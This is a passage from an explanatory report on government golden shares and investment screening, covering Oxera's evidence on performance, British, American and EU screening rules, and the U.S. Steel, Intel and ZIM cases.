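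Oxera found a similar effect at Cimpor, a Portuguese cement company. In June 2000 a bidder made an offer on condition that the government give up its special rights, and Cimpor's shares rose significantly. Investors in takeover targets have a lot to lose from a cap. In a study of European takeovers cited by Oxera, targets' share prices rose by 23% in the two months before a bid was announced and by another 9% when it was announced.

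All this evidence concerns powers to stop someone from buying a company. We can learn much less from it about a power like Belgium's, which allows anyone to buy the company but lets a minister object if the new owner tries to sell the pipelines. Such a veto might deter a buyer who planned to break up the business but hardly matter to one who wanted to run it.

Investors did not react much to the court's rulings either. BAA's shares gained less than 2% on the day of the judgment in its case, according to The Independent's *Court orders Government to abandon golden share in BAA*. Oxera found that the shares also rose around the time the government later announced that it would redeem the golden share, but both gains had disappeared 20 trading days later. Oxera explains this by saying that investors had long expected the changes. Investors may also have thought that the golden share made little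 difference to BAA's value, and we cannot tell from share prices alone which explanation is right.

### Do golden shares make companies perform worse?

Golden shares could harm a company's performance because a cap protects poor managers from a takeover and a veto lets ministers interfere in business decisions. Oxera looked for these effects at Cimpor, Volkswagen, BAA, Portugal Telecom, the Spanish oil company Repsol YPF and the Dutch telecommunications company KPN. It compared each with similar companies over roughly the decade to 2004.

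Four of the six companies tended to do worse than those they were compared with, at least on operating measures such as output per employee. Cimpor and BAA did better. BAA produced an average of €227,000 per employee between 1995 and 2002, compared with €125,200 at other airport operators, but its return on capital was about the same as theirs.

These comparisons are weak evidence in either direction. BAA used more capital than the other airports, which would raise its output per employee with or without a golden share. Several of the other airports also had large state shareholders, so they were a poor guide to how BAA would have performed without state influence. Oxera described its results as inconclusive.

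In 2000, Boardman and Laurin studied a larger sample of 99 privatised companies from several countries. They found that golden shares had a statistically significant negative effect on long-run share price performance, according to Oxera. Their study deserves more weight than six case studies because it controlled for other influences on performance. It still has a selection problem, because governments tend to keep golden shares in companies they consider strategic. Those companies may face more political pressure and tighter regulation anyway, which is difficult to control for fully.

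All twelve electricity companies greatly outperformed the stock market after privatisation, which complicates the case that golden shares did harm. This doesn't show that the golden shares helped, because many observers thought that the government had sold the companies too cheaply and that the regulator had been too lenient. It suggests that other things mattered more. When the regulator said in March 1995 that he was considering tighter price controls, the companies' shares fell by an average of 16% relative to the market, a bigger move than the one that followed news of the first takeover bid.

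Oxera nevertheless concluded that special rights tend to damage long-term performance. It relied mainly on earlier research, including studies finding that companies generally do worse when their managers are safe from takeover. Its own data provide much stronger support for the narrower claim that ownership caps prevent takeovers and cost shareholders the premium a bidder would have paid.

Oxera also did not assess in detail the social benefits that special rights might bring, such as a more secure energy supply, so its results cannot show whether those rights did more good than harm. But it argued that public policy could justify control over particular company decisions more easily than a ban on takeovers. Belgium's veto over pipeline sales is much closer to that kind of control than BAA's 15% cap.

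## Can investment screening replace golden shares?

Investment screening can do much of what a golden share does to keep out unwanted buyers, but it cannot replace a veto over a company's later decisions, because a government can usually screen a company only when somebody is buying into it. Lasting conditions on approved deals narrow that gap if officials check that companies comply. In 2025 several governments took a golden share as well.

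### From notification to decision

Britain's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* lets ministers review deals that give a buyer control of a company. A buyer gains control when its stake passes 25% or 50% of the shares or votes, reaches 75%, or carries enough votes to pass or block any class of resolution. A smaller stake also counts if it gives the buyer material influence over the company's policy. British buyers face the same rules as foreign ones.

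A deal can go through four stages:

1. **Notification.** In 17 sensitive sectors, including defence and artificial intelligence, most buyers who gain control must notify the government and wait for approval. A deal completed without approval is legally void. In other sectors, notification is voluntary.
2. **First review.** Officials have 30 working days to clear the deal or "call it in" for a full assessment. Ministers can also call in a deal that nobody notified, generally up to five years after it took place.
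3. **Full assessment.** This lasts 30 working days. Ministers can add another 45, and more if the buyer agrees. The clock stops while officials wait for information they have demanded.
4. **Decision.** The minister either clears the deal or makes a final order, which can impose conditions, block the deal or unwind it.

To make a final order, the minister must find that the deal probably creates a risk to national security, and must reasonably consider the order necessary and proportionate. The government must publish a notice of each final order. Until then, it need not publish anything about the deal, according to its page *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022).

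In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of departments chaired by the Treasury, reviews only deals with foreign investors. Filing is voluntary except for some deals that involve critical technologies or investors backed by foreign governments. According to the CFIUS annual report for 2025, the parties can send either a short declaration, which the committee must answer within 30 days, or a full notice, which starts a 45-day review. An investigation of up to 45 more days may follow. If the committee thinks conditions would not remove the risk, it can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to prohibit it.

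EU member states screen deals under their own laws, and the EU does not approve or block deals itself. Since October 2020, an EU regulation has let member states exchange information with each other and the Commission. By the end of 2024, 24 of the 27 had a screening law, according to ECGI.

A revised EU regulation will require every member state to have an investment screening mechanism. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 11 December 2025, Parliament and the Council adopted the text in May and June 2026, and it entered into force on 16 July, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026). Member states have until 17 January 2028 to bring their laws into line, according to *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026) by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

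The new EU rules set a minimum list of sectors that every member state must screen, including military equipment, energy and artificial intelligence. They also cover foreign investors who buy through a subsidiary in the EU, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026). That should make it harder for an American or Chinese buyer to avoid screening by setting up a company in a member state such as Luxembourg. Every member state will also need the power to call in deals that nobody notified, going back at least 15 months, according to Arthur Cox's *FDI Screening in Ireland* (2026). Member states will still make the final decision on each investment.

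### How often governments intervene

Britain and the United States rarely block a deal outright. The British figures below come from Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), a law firm's summary of the government's report, and the American figures come from CFIUS.

| | Britain, April 2025 to March 2026 | United States, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 1,324 notifications | 207 notices and 140 declarations |
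| Closer scrutiny | 60 call-ins | 114 investigations |
| Conditions | 8 final orders | 25 notices, of which 15 ended in clearance under an agreement |
| Prohibitions | 1 | 2 |

The two American prohibitions understate the committee's influence. Buyers abandoned another seven deals after CFIUS either found no conditions that would remove the risk or proposed conditions they would not accept. But the 207 notices cover fewer than 207 deals, because parties often withdraw a notice and refile it to gain time, as they did with 51 of them.

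EU governments notified 477 investments to the EU mechanism in 2024, the latest figure. This does not show how many deals they blocked or approved with conditions. The number of notifications may also fall under the revised regulation, which will send only high-risk cases to the mechanism, according to the European Commission's *EU strengthens its foreign investment screening framework* (2026).

Britain intervenes in a small share of the deals it screens partly because many of them are harmless. Defence accounts for 58% of notifications, and the sector is defined broadly enough to include indirect subcontractors to the Ministry of Defence, according to White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026). Buyers linked to China made 2% of notifications but received 30% of call-ins. British buyers also face intervention, since five of the nine final orders involved a buyer with links to Britain.

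In that respect the Act reaches further than the special share in BAE Systems, which restricts only foreign holdings. But the share's 15% cap is well below the Act's first fixed threshold of 25%, and it applies to every foreign investor without anyone having to show that the investor is dangerous. The share is also quicker than screening, which took a median of 122 working days, or nearly six months, from notification to decision in cases that ended in a final order.

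Screening also requires a security reason. A government will struggle to find one for keeping a company's headquarters or tax residence at home, which is probably why British ministers negotiated the Royal Mail share separately from their security order.

### Why some countries gave up golden shares more easily

The political scientist Benjamin Werner (2017) studied how member states responded when the EU's court struck down golden shares. He found that governments gave them up more readily if they had another way to protect the same interests, and that this mattered more than the pressure to comply or the costs of legal uncertainty.

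According to ECGI, France had a screening regime for energy investments when it gave up its golden share in the oil company Elf, and Britain had regulators for water and electricity. Germany and Italy had no comparable fallback and resisted giving up their reserved powers for years. Italy lost court cases in 2000, 2005 and 2009, while Germany rewrote its Volkswagen law to keep the 20% blocking minority.

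An earlier conference paper, Werner's *Why is the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted?* (2015), gives a different reason for France's calm. By the time the court ruled in 2002, the golden share had already served its purpose. In 1999 Elf looked vulnerable to a foreign takeover, and the government wanted it to merge with its French rival TotalFina. When Elf's managers resisted, the government threatened to use the share to stop them from finding a foreign rescuer, and they agreed to the merger that September. The finance minister thought the combined company was too large for any British or American oil company to take over.

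Without the special share in the airport operator BAA, British ministers could still influence the company's profits and expansion through regulation. The Civil Aviation Authority capped what BAA could charge at its three London airports, and the government decided whether it could build new runways.

Germany was defending workers' power to block plant moves at Volkswagen, which investment screening would not have provided. The Volkswagen law required a two-thirds majority on the supervisory board to open or relocate a plant, and workers' representatives held half the seats. The court had condemned other rules in the law but had not ruled on this one, and Germany kept it. When the Commission went back to court, Porsche, which was planning to take over Volkswagen, supported it.

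Werner's evidence supports the general claim that governments give up golden shares when they have other protection, but it is weaker support for the idea that screening alone is enough. Of the fallbacks described here, only the one for Elf involved screening, and the merger had already removed much of the danger in that case. Britain relied on regulators, whose powers apply whether or not anyone is buying the company.

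### When nobody is buying the company

Suppose a fund buys 30% of a British chip designer and the government clears the deal. Three years later, the board closes the company's main laboratory and dismisses the engineers. Nobody has gained control of anything, so the Act gives ministers no new opportunity to intervene. They could review the investment again if the fund raised its stake to 55%, but the laboratory would already be closed.

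A company whose ownership never changes can also appoint a foreign chief executive or stop making a component that the armed forces need, and the screening authorities will have no deal to review. In the United States, clearance also gives the parties a "safe harbor", so neither CFIUS nor the president will reopen the deal unless, for example, the parties gave false information or materially broke an agreement.

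British law partly addresses this problem because it covers assets as well as companies. These assets include source code, algorithms and trade secrets, and a buyer gains control of one by acquiring a right to use it or to direct its use. If the chip designer licensed its designs to another company, ministers could call in the licence even though no shares had changed hands. The Act therefore partly overlaps with the Rolls-Royce share, which lets ministers veto large disposals. Neither power would let ministers prevent the laboratory's closure, because closing it transfers nothing to anyone.

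### Conditions that last after the deal

Governments can influence a company's later conduct by making approval depend on promises. The conditions that CFIUS agreed or imposed in 2025 included:

- keeping certain facilities and operations in the United States
- limiting who could see sensitive technology
- guaranteeing supplies to the government for a set period
- consulting the government before certain business decisions
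- reserving rights for the government if the company left a line of business
- appointing a security officer, director or board observer approved by the government

Unlike a veto, conditions like these can require a company to act. A British final order can appoint someone to run or supervise particular activities. Ministers must keep each order under review and can vary or revoke it. In 2025–26, they varied three orders and revoked two.

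But the conditions have to address a risk that comes from the deal. If a company was already neglecting a factory under its previous owner, a government would struggle to argue that the purchase created the problem. The government also has to think of the right conditions when it reviews the deal. A ministry that did not foresee the laboratory's closure would have no promise to enforce, though a British minister might try to vary the order.

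Companies' promises also do little if nobody checks that they are kept. At the end of 2025 CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions, and its member agencies had made 40 site visits during the year. At that rate, visiting each company once would take almost six years, assuming one agreement per visit. The agencies made 79 visits in 2024, when CFIUS also imposed five civil penalties, according to Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*. A government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 may explain part of the drop in visits.

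Besides site visits, CFIUS uses company reports, outside auditors and independent monitors to check compliance. It can also start a new review if a company seriously breaks its agreement. The president could then order the buyer to sell, which is a far bigger threat than most fines. Still, CFIUS acknowledges that many breaches do not lead to a penalty.

Britain has been lenient with buyers who fail to notify the government of a deal. Those who complete one without the required approval risk a penalty of £10 million or 5% of turnover, whichever is higher, but the government has not imposed one since the regime began in January 2022, according to White & Case. Officials found 42 possible offences in 2025–26, by Clifford Chance's count, and accepted assurances that the buyers would not do it again. This leniency is easy to defend when the deal itself was harmless, but it gives little indication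 of how ministers would respond if a company broke an important condition.

### Using a golden share as well

Because conditions have these weaknesses, some governments now combine screening with a golden share. The U.S. Steel deal in June 2025 was the first publicly known case in which CFIUS took a golden share in addition to a negotiated agreement. According to Freshfields, European governments have mostly negotiated golden shares outside the formal screening process.

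In April 2025, the American private equity firm CD&R bought half of Opella, the drugmaker Sanofi's consumer health business. Opella makes Doliprane, a household-name painkiller in France, and the sale caused a political row. France's state development bank, Bpifrance, took a 1.8% stake, which came with a board seat and a guarantee that production of certain medicines would stay in France.

A stake that small would never win a board seat in an ordinary shareholder vote, so the state's influence comes from the terms it negotiated. The seat lets the state see the company's plans long after the purchase, when a screening authority would have to rely on reports and inspections. But the arrangement might be open to legal challenge, because the EU's court objected to similar influence at Volkswagen, although Germany had imposed that influence by law rather than negotiating it.

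Opella may not remain the only French case. In November 2025 Freshfields reported that talks over the sale of another French drugmaker, Biogaran, to the investment firm BC Partners included a possible golden share.

Australia's arrangement with the shipbuilder Austal goes further, because it did not depend on anyone buying the company. Austal, the country's largest defence exporter, offered the government a golden share in 2025, which ECGI calls "self-imposed". The government can use its veto rights over the subsidiary that builds warships even if Austal's ownership does not change.

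The government's call option, which it can use if control of Austal changes, gives it a choice that screening does not. A screening authority that distrusts a buyer can block the deal or attach conditions, but it cannot take over the shipyard. Assuming the option covers the warship subsidiary, the government could let someone buy the rest of Austal and keep the warship business out of the buyer's hands. That prospect alone might put off a bidder who mainly wanted the warship business, which helps explain why a company would volunteer for such an arrangement.

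## What control did Washington gain over U.S. Steel?

The US government gained a veto over investment cuts, plant closures and moves abroad at U.S. Steel, along with the right to choose one director. It demanded these powers in return for letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company in June 2025. It holds them through a single share that pays no dividend, and Donald Trump controls that share for as long as he is president. In September 2025, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop work at an Illinois plant after the government threatened to use the share. The government probably did not issue a formal veto.

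### How a blocked takeover became an approved one

Nippon Steel agreed to buy U.S. Steel in December 2023 for $55 a share, about 40% above the market price. The United Steelworkers union opposed the sale, as did Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Trump during the 2024 election campaign. CFIUS could not agree and passed the case to Biden, who prohibited the purchase on 3 January 2025.

The committee mainly worried that a global company might one day cut American steelmaking capacity to suit its operations elsewhere, according to *Following De Novo CFIUS Review, U.S. Government Approves Nippon Steel's Proposed Acquisition* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Cravath. The companies sued, arguing that Biden's order was politically motivated.

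In April Trump ordered a new review, relying on a clause in Biden's order that reserved the president's authority to issue further orders. Cooley, Carone and Liu (2025), in *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*, call this the first time a president reopened a case that a predecessor had closed. On 13 June Trump accepted Biden's finding that the purchase might harm national security, but decided that a security agreement could deal with the threat. The sale closed five days later. Trump's order contains the same clause, so a later president could also reopen the case.

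### What the company needs consent to do

The government holds one share of Class G preferred stock. It cannot transfer the share and has no vote beyond the listed rights, according to Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025) in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*. The security agreement is secret, but U.S. Steel had to write the share's terms into its certificate of incorporation, which it filed publicly in June 2025. The main restrictions below come from reports on that filing by Argus Media (*Nippon adopts terms for US Steel purchase*, 2025), S&P Global (2025) and The Deep Dive (*US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'*).

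| Subject | What U.S. Steel may not do without consent |
|---|---|
| Plants | Close, idle or sell Granite City Works before 18 June 2027, or any other US steel plant before 18 June 2035 |
| Investment | Reduce, waive or delay the $10.8 billion that Nippon Steel promised to invest by 2028 |
| Location | Move production or jobs abroad, move the headquarters from Pittsburgh, or move the company's legal home out of the United States |
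| Name | Stop being called United States Steel Corporation |
| Acquisitions | Make a material purchase of a competing US business |
| Supplies | Make material changes to its sources of raw materials and steel, with some exceptions |
| Prices | Let average spot prices fall below 85% of a six-month market average |

The plant rules allow temporary idling and make an exception for events outside the company's control.

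The share's most valuable power ends in June 2027, although Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has called the share "perpetual". From then, U.S. Steel could close Granite City without seeking approval, as long as the work went to another American plant. The company has since adopted a new version of the certificate, which may have changed these terms.

Nippon Steel promised investments that include $3.1 billion at Gary Works in Indiana and $2.4 billion at Mon Valley Works in Pennsylvania, and the government can use its veto to stop the company from backing out. A veto alone cannot make a company invest, so the government has much less hold over investment after 2028, when most of the promised spending ends.

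The share also changes what happens if the company disobeys. CFIUS can seek penalties after a breach of an ordinary security agreement, but the certificate makes anything the company does without the necessary consent "null and void". This remedy is strong against a merger or a change of name, which a court can treat as never having happened, but less useful against a plant closure, because someone would still have to restart the plant.

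### Who holds the share

While Trump is president, the certificate requires the written consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee". At any other time, it requires the consent of the Treasury and Commerce departments. The Associated Press reported this wording in *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won't have*. The White House replied that the share belonged to "whoever the president is", which is not what the certificate provides.

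The practical difference may be small. Stephen Heifetz, a former CFIUS official, told S&P Global that the agencies ultimately report to the president. A successor who wanted to stop a closure could instruct the two departments to refuse consent. But the current arrangement lets one person decide without either department's agreement.

The certificate limits whom Trump can choose as a designee. It excludes three named people and anyone acting for Ancora, an investment firm that had campaigned to replace U.S. Steel's management. These exclusions would be unnecessary if the designee had to be a government official. The company seems to have worried that a president might give the vetoes to a hostile investor.

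### A government lawyer in an "independent" seat

Trump filled both roles on 20 November 2025, in a *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation Senior Vice President*. William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, became the designee who can give or refuse consent. David Shapiro, chief counsel of the Commerce Department's Investment Accelerator, became the Class G director. Each man keeps his role while he works for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise.

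When the deal closed, the companies said this seat was for an "independent director". Shapiro is independent of Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel's managers, which is what the word usually means on a company board, but not of the government. He works for one of the two departments that will inherit the vetoes, and he loses the seat if he leaves government.

U.S. Steel itself named its other independent directors in July 2025, choosing a former AT&T executive, a former head of Lockheed Martin and a retired admiral, according to Nippon Steel's *U. S. Steel Announces Board of Directors* (2025). They brought the board to seven members, four of them US citizens. If nobody left to make room for Shapiro, he has one vote in eight.

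The government-appointed director has too little power to control the board, but he can tell the government what the board is planning. Washington already had another source of information, because the security agreement requires a committee of three independent directors to monitor compliance and report to both the government and the board.

### Did the government veto the Granite City plan?

Granite City Works, near St Louis, no longer makes its own steel. U.S. Steel idled one of its blast furnaces in 2019 and the other in 2023, and the plant now rolls slabs made elsewhere into sheet. In early September 2025 the company told the roughly 800 workers that the rolling would also stop in November. It planned to concentrate the work at Mon Valley and Gary, but promised not to lay anyone off or cut pay.

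Lutnick phoned David Burritt, the chief executive, and told him that the government would not let U.S. Steel stop sending slabs to the plant and that Trump would use the golden share. This account comes from unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal, as Paoli (2025) reported in *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel*. On 19 September the company reversed course and said it would keep supplying the plant "indefinitely".

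Accounts differ on whether the government used its veto or only threatened to. *Did President Trump Intervene to Keep Granite City Works Open?* (2025), an article on a local site, reports that Lutnick said on CNBC before the reversal that Trump had "enforced it". *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a 2026 article in the Harvard Law Review, also treats the episode as a use of the veto. But the White House said on 22 September that it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", according to the Associated Press article *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (2025). U.S. Steel refused to discuss it.

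I think the White House's version is the most likely, because the White House had every reason to claim a formal veto if there had been one. Lutnick later moved closer to that version. About a year after the deal, a reporter asked him whether the government had exercised the share or influenced the company indirectly. He answered "A little bit", but indicated that the government had not needed to use the share (CBS News, *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*).

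U.S. Steel needs written consent before it idles a plant, so a threat to refuse consent differs little from a veto. Trump could have stopped the plan by not signing anything. It is less clear whether the plan needed consent. U.S. Steel insisted that it was complying with the agreement, and it may have thought that a plant with a full payroll was not idle. The union accused it of trying to "wiggle out" of its commitments. The company gave way before anyone had to resolve that question.

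The share was not the only pressure on the company. The local member of Congress, Nikki Budzinski, also claimed credit for the reversal. But a direct warning from the commerce secretary, backed by a legal power over plant closures, probably mattered most. In June, Nippon Steel's chief executive, Eiji Hashimoto, had said that the share would not stop the company from taking any management action it thought appropriate, but three months later it apparently did (Sarkar, *Nippon Steel CEO says US golden share in US Steel won't limit management freedom*, 2025).

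### How the share affected union talks in 2026

Wage negotiations next tested the golden share, though nobody had to invoke it. U.S. Steel and its competitor Cleveland-Cliffs began parallel talks with the United Steelworkers in July 2026. When the contracts ran out, the parties extended them by 30 days, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg Law article.

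Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, argued that the share helped the union by giving it some protection against jobs moving abroad, which it would normally have to bargain for. Cleveland-Cliffs might then have to offer something similar to avoid a strike. But the share could also make U.S. Steel more cautious about wages, because a company that needs permission to close plants or delay investment has fewer ways to save money if steel prices fall.

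The union's biggest fear was that Nippon Steel would move work to non-union plants, and the ban on moving jobs abroad does not stop it from doing so within the United States. The closure rules would stop it from shutting the original plant completely before the relevant date, but workers could still lose jobs gradually. Velazquez also called the share a "wild card", because its value to workers depends on what the president wants.

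### How the Intel stake differs

The government's interest in Intel is almost the opposite of its interest in U.S. Steel. In August 2025 it obtained about 10% of the chipmaker in an $8.9 billion deal that made it the largest shareholder, but it did not get a board seat.

The government's 10% stake in Intel entitles it to a tenth of any dividends, and it gains or loses money as the share price moves. If the shares doubled, the stake would be worth about $17.8 billion. But the stake does not by itself let the government stop Intel from closing a factory. At U.S. Steel, the government can stop a closure but has no financial interest in the result, so Nippon Steel would bear any losses from keeping the Granite City plant open.

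The Intel deal shows the administration did not need a foreign takeover to take a stake in a company. The Defense Department had also become the largest shareholder in the rare earths miner MP Materials. Days after the Intel deal, Lutnick said officials were discussing stakes in defence companies and called Lockheed Martin "basically an arm of the US government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick Suggests Looking at Defense Sector After Intel Deal* (2025).

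### Is the golden share legal?

No American statute specifically provides for a golden share in a company like U.S. Steel. The government relies on section 721 of the Defense Production Act, the law behind CFIUS, which lets it impose or negotiate "any agreement or condition" to address a security risk from a foreign acquisition. The Harvard Law Review article argues that this wording is broad enough to cover a golden share and that a legal challenge would probably fail.

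Its argument has three steps. First, the law bars courts from reviewing a president's finding that an acquisition threatens national security. Second, courts can review the terms of a security agreement, which must resolve the risk from the acquisition, but the president largely defines that risk. Third, companies can still bring constitutional claims, but the terms of the U.S. Steel agreement do not seem to infringe any right that the Supreme Court has given to corporations.

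The main precedent is *Ralls v. CFIUS*, a 2014 appeals court decision. It held that the government must tell a company what it has decided, show it the unclassified evidence and give it a chance to answer that evidence. Nothing suggests that the government failed to do this when it approved the U.S. Steel deal. Even if it had, it could probably fix the problem by repeating the process properly.

This is a good argument about what a court would do, but it doesn't show that every term has a security purpose. CFIUS was worried about steelmaking capacity, so a veto over plant closures makes sense. The security reason for a veto over changing U.S. Steel's name is much harder to see. The courts may never decide the question, because the companies best placed to sue accepted the terms to get their deal approved.

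Section 721 does not cover the Intel stake because it applies to foreign acquisitions, and Intel was not being acquired. A government that wants shares in a domestic company needs another source of authority, such as the law that funds a subsidy or purchase.

CFIUS needs a foreign deal to review, and the parties can abandon that deal. Cooley and colleagues therefore overstate the risk when they warn that CFIUS could now "effectively nationalize" any American business with a conceivable link to national or economic security. But their warning is more plausible for a company that badly needs foreign money, as U.S. Steel said it did.

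### The case for and against the share

The most common objection is that the share gives too much power to one person. David McCall, then president of the United Steelworkers, said Trump had "assumed a startling degree of personal power over a corporation", according to the Star Tribune. Trump had put it more simply before approving the deal: "We have a golden share, which I control." Bauerle Danzman (2025) quotes the remark in *Did Trump effectively nationalize US Steel with his 'golden share'?*

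Others object to how many decisions the share covers. The Competitive Enterprise Institute argues in *Trump's 'Golden Share' breaches government's proper role* that the share "effectively turns U.S. Steel into a state-owned enterprise" for investment decisions. I think this is overstated, because the government cannot choose the projects or take the profits. Lincicome (2026) describes the deal in *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism* as part of a wider pattern that threatens the competition and innovation behind American prosperity.

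Defenders reply that much of this is normal. David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official who worked on foreign investment, told S&P Global that the share was "not that different from what CFIUS often does". Security agreements have long let the government approve directors and have a say in plant closures. Cravath agrees about those powers, but points out that they usually cover a few decisions closely tied to the security risk. It also distinguishes approving a company's board candidate from appointing a director.

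Lutnick defends the arrangement by saying that companies naturally try to maximise profit, while the government wants them to "maximize mission". In practice, U.S. Steel has to consider steelworkers and American production when it looks for savings. That is a reason for the state to have some influence, but not for the president to hold it personally.

The Harvard Law Review article makes a better case for the share by pointing to its flexibility. An ordinary security agreement might ban a closure outright, whereas a company with a golden share can ask for consent and explain why circumstances have changed. But nobody knows in advance whether the government will consent. The published terms list the decisions that need consent but give no grounds for refusing it. The EU's court found the same fault in France's share in Elf. The article itself accepts that the prospect of continuing government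 involvement could put off investors whose deals pose little risk.

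## How often have governments used their vetoes?

Governments rarely use golden shares to issue a formal veto. More often they threaten one, negotiate conditions for their consent, or give up the right to veto. In 2026, for example, Israeli ministers opposed the sale of the shipping line ZIM, but the buyers are rewriting their plan and can apply again. Buyers who expect a refusal tend not to bid, so golden shares can have a significant effect even when vetoes are rare.

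### Threats, bargains and waivers

A formal veto is a refusal of consent under the terms of the share. Governments have sometimes issued one, but those in the table below got results, or gave up their rights, without doing so.

| Case | Right held | Decision at stake | What the government did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elf, France, 1999 | Approval of large shareholdings | Whether a foreign company could rescue Elf from a French bid | Threatened to refuse | Elf's managers agreed to merge with TotalFina |
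| U.S. Steel, United States, 2025 | Consent to idling or closing a plant | End of work at Granite City | Threatened to use the share | The company kept the plant supplied |
| ZIM, Israel, 2026 | Consent to a change of control | Sale and break-up of the company | Opposed the first plan and required a new application | The buyers are revising their plan |
| BAE Systems, Britain, 2002 | Consent to changes in protected articles | Removal of the limit on combined foreign holdings | Agreed, but kept the 15% limit on each foreign holder | Foreign investors can together own any proportion of the company |
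| Regional electricity companies, Britain, 1995 | Protection of a 15% ownership cap | Takeovers | Let the shares expire | Eleven of the twelve companies changed hands |

In July 1999, two months before Elf gave in, the EU commissioner Mario Monti already suspected that France would use its golden share to keep British and American companies out of the contest, according to The Independent's *Outlook* (1999).

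The same column argued that Britain had little reason to keep its own golden shares, since ministers rarely used them. It also reported that the Treasury had trouble remembering how many it had and eventually said fourteen. That figure looks too low, because a minister listed 25 four years later.

In 1999, foreign investors together could hold no more than 29.5% of BAE Systems. Ministers later removed this limit in stages, which opened most of the company to foreign investors. A list of vetoes would not include this change.

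### Israel's unfinished decision on ZIM

In February 2026 the German shipping company Hapag-Lloyd and the Israeli private equity firm FIMI agreed to buy ZIM for about $4.2 billion, or $35 a share, according to Globes' *Can the ZIM deal be salvaged?* (2026). Hapag-Lloyd would take the international business, which is most of the company. FIMI would take a smaller company, ZIM Israel, with the routes that serve Israeli ports.

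ZIM's shareholders approved the sale by a large majority, but it also needs the state's consent. Israel's golden share restricts who can gain control of ZIM and lets the state veto transfers of certain assets. The election of directors is also subject to the share's terms, according to a shareholder notice from ZIM (2025).

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said in July that the sale of Zim to FIMI and Hapag-Lloyd was "off the table entirely", but officials continued to assess it. They postponed their decision to 9 September and gave the buyers a chance to meet the eight public bodies involved, according to חזני (2026), in *המדינה תתנגד למכירת צים; שימוע לפימי ולהאפאג-לויד הגרמנית בספטמבר*. FIMI complained that the shipping authority had based its objections on factual errors.

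The buyers then began to change their offer. Hapag-Lloyd promised to secure Israel's access to shipping routes from Asia and to prevent foreign interference with sensitive cargo, according to MarineLink's *Hapag-Lloyd Revising $4.2B ZIM Offer to Address Israeli Concerns* (2026). The new plan would also strengthen the golden share's protections (Globes' *Hapag-Lloyd, FIMI to submit improved offer for ZIM* (2026)). Globes' *Hapag-Lloyd, FIMI submit revised offer for ZIM* (2026) reported on 24 September that the price stayed the same.

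Four days later the Finance Ministry came out against the original plan in a 33-page paper, which Globes' *Treasury opposes ZIM deal* (2026) summarises. Its main objections were:

- ZIM Israel would depend on Hapag-Lloyd and would have no independent route to East Asia.
- FIMI would invest no equity at the start, so it would have too little to lose if the company failed.
- The business forecast was too optimistic for such a volatile industry.
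- ZIM Israel would run relatively old ships and lose the advantages of size.
- Qatar and Saudi Arabia, which own 12.3% and 10.2% of Hapag-Lloyd, might use their influence against Israel in a crisis.

The ministry also doubted that the golden share would be enough after the sale. ZIM Israel would have to comply with the share's terms, but the ministry said the state could not ensure effective Israeli control or the upkeep of a suitable fleet. It wanted officials to review which interests the share protects and what rights it gives.

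This worry is reasonable, because the share already required ZIM to own at least eleven ships, and at one point after its stock market flotation it owned fewer. A minimum fleet is also of limited use if the company that owns the ships cannot make money. The state's best chance to fix these weaknesses is before it consents, while the buyers still need its approval.

On 29 September the Government Companies Authority, which handles the state's consent, stopped work on the original application. Its director told ZIM that a revised plan would need a new, complete and binding application approved by all the parties. That ended the first plan, but a sale is still possible because the buyers have until June 2027 to complete one. In October the transport minister joined the finance minister in opposing the plan to split ZIM, because it did not guarantee an independent national shipping capability,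 according to *שרת התחבורה מתנגדת לעסקת צים* (זגריזק, 2026).

On 18 November the sale still needed Israel's consent, although the companies were aiming to complete it in the first quarter of 2027 (MarineLink's *ZIM Q3 Profit Surges to $830M as Freight Rates Rise 55%* (2026)). At the end of the month Hapag-Lloyd still had not submitted its updated offer, according to Globes' *ZIM's profitability beats most of shipping industry* (2026). The companies' timetable looks ambitious because several ministers oppose the sale and officials will have to assess the new plan from the beginning.

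### Why governments give their consent

A higher price gives a government little reason to consent to a takeover unless it also owns ordinary shares. If Hapag-Lloyd raised its offer for ZIM from $35 to $40 a share, ZIM's shareholders would receive the extra $5 and the state would earn nothing from its golden share. The higher price might make a refusal harder to defend in public, but it would not resolve the Finance Ministry's concerns about ships and routes.

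Promises about jobs, production or supply are more useful because they address the government's objections. Nippon Steel promised $10.8 billion of investment before Trump let it buy U.S. Steel. A buyer can also offer to leave the state's rights in place. By January 2018 Boeing was willing to preserve Brazil's golden share in a deal with the aircraft maker Embraer. That share gives Brazil a veto over military programmes and changes of control, so keeping it would let the state intervene again later.

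The identity of the buyer can matter more than any promise the buyer makes. France used its golden share in Elf to help a French bidder, TotalFina, against possible foreign rivals. A minister who can lift a cap on shareholdings for one bidder and not another is in effect choosing the owner, even if the cap itself looks neutral.

A change of government can also change whether a sale is allowed, as it did when Trump approved the U.S. Steel sale that Biden had prohibited. Both presidents used investment screening powers, but a golden share gives the person in office at least as much discretion. In Israel, ZIM's workers' committee has lobbied ministers from the governing Likud party to stop the company's sale, and in August the state was expected to declare its opposition before the elections.

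### Why a powerful veto may never be used

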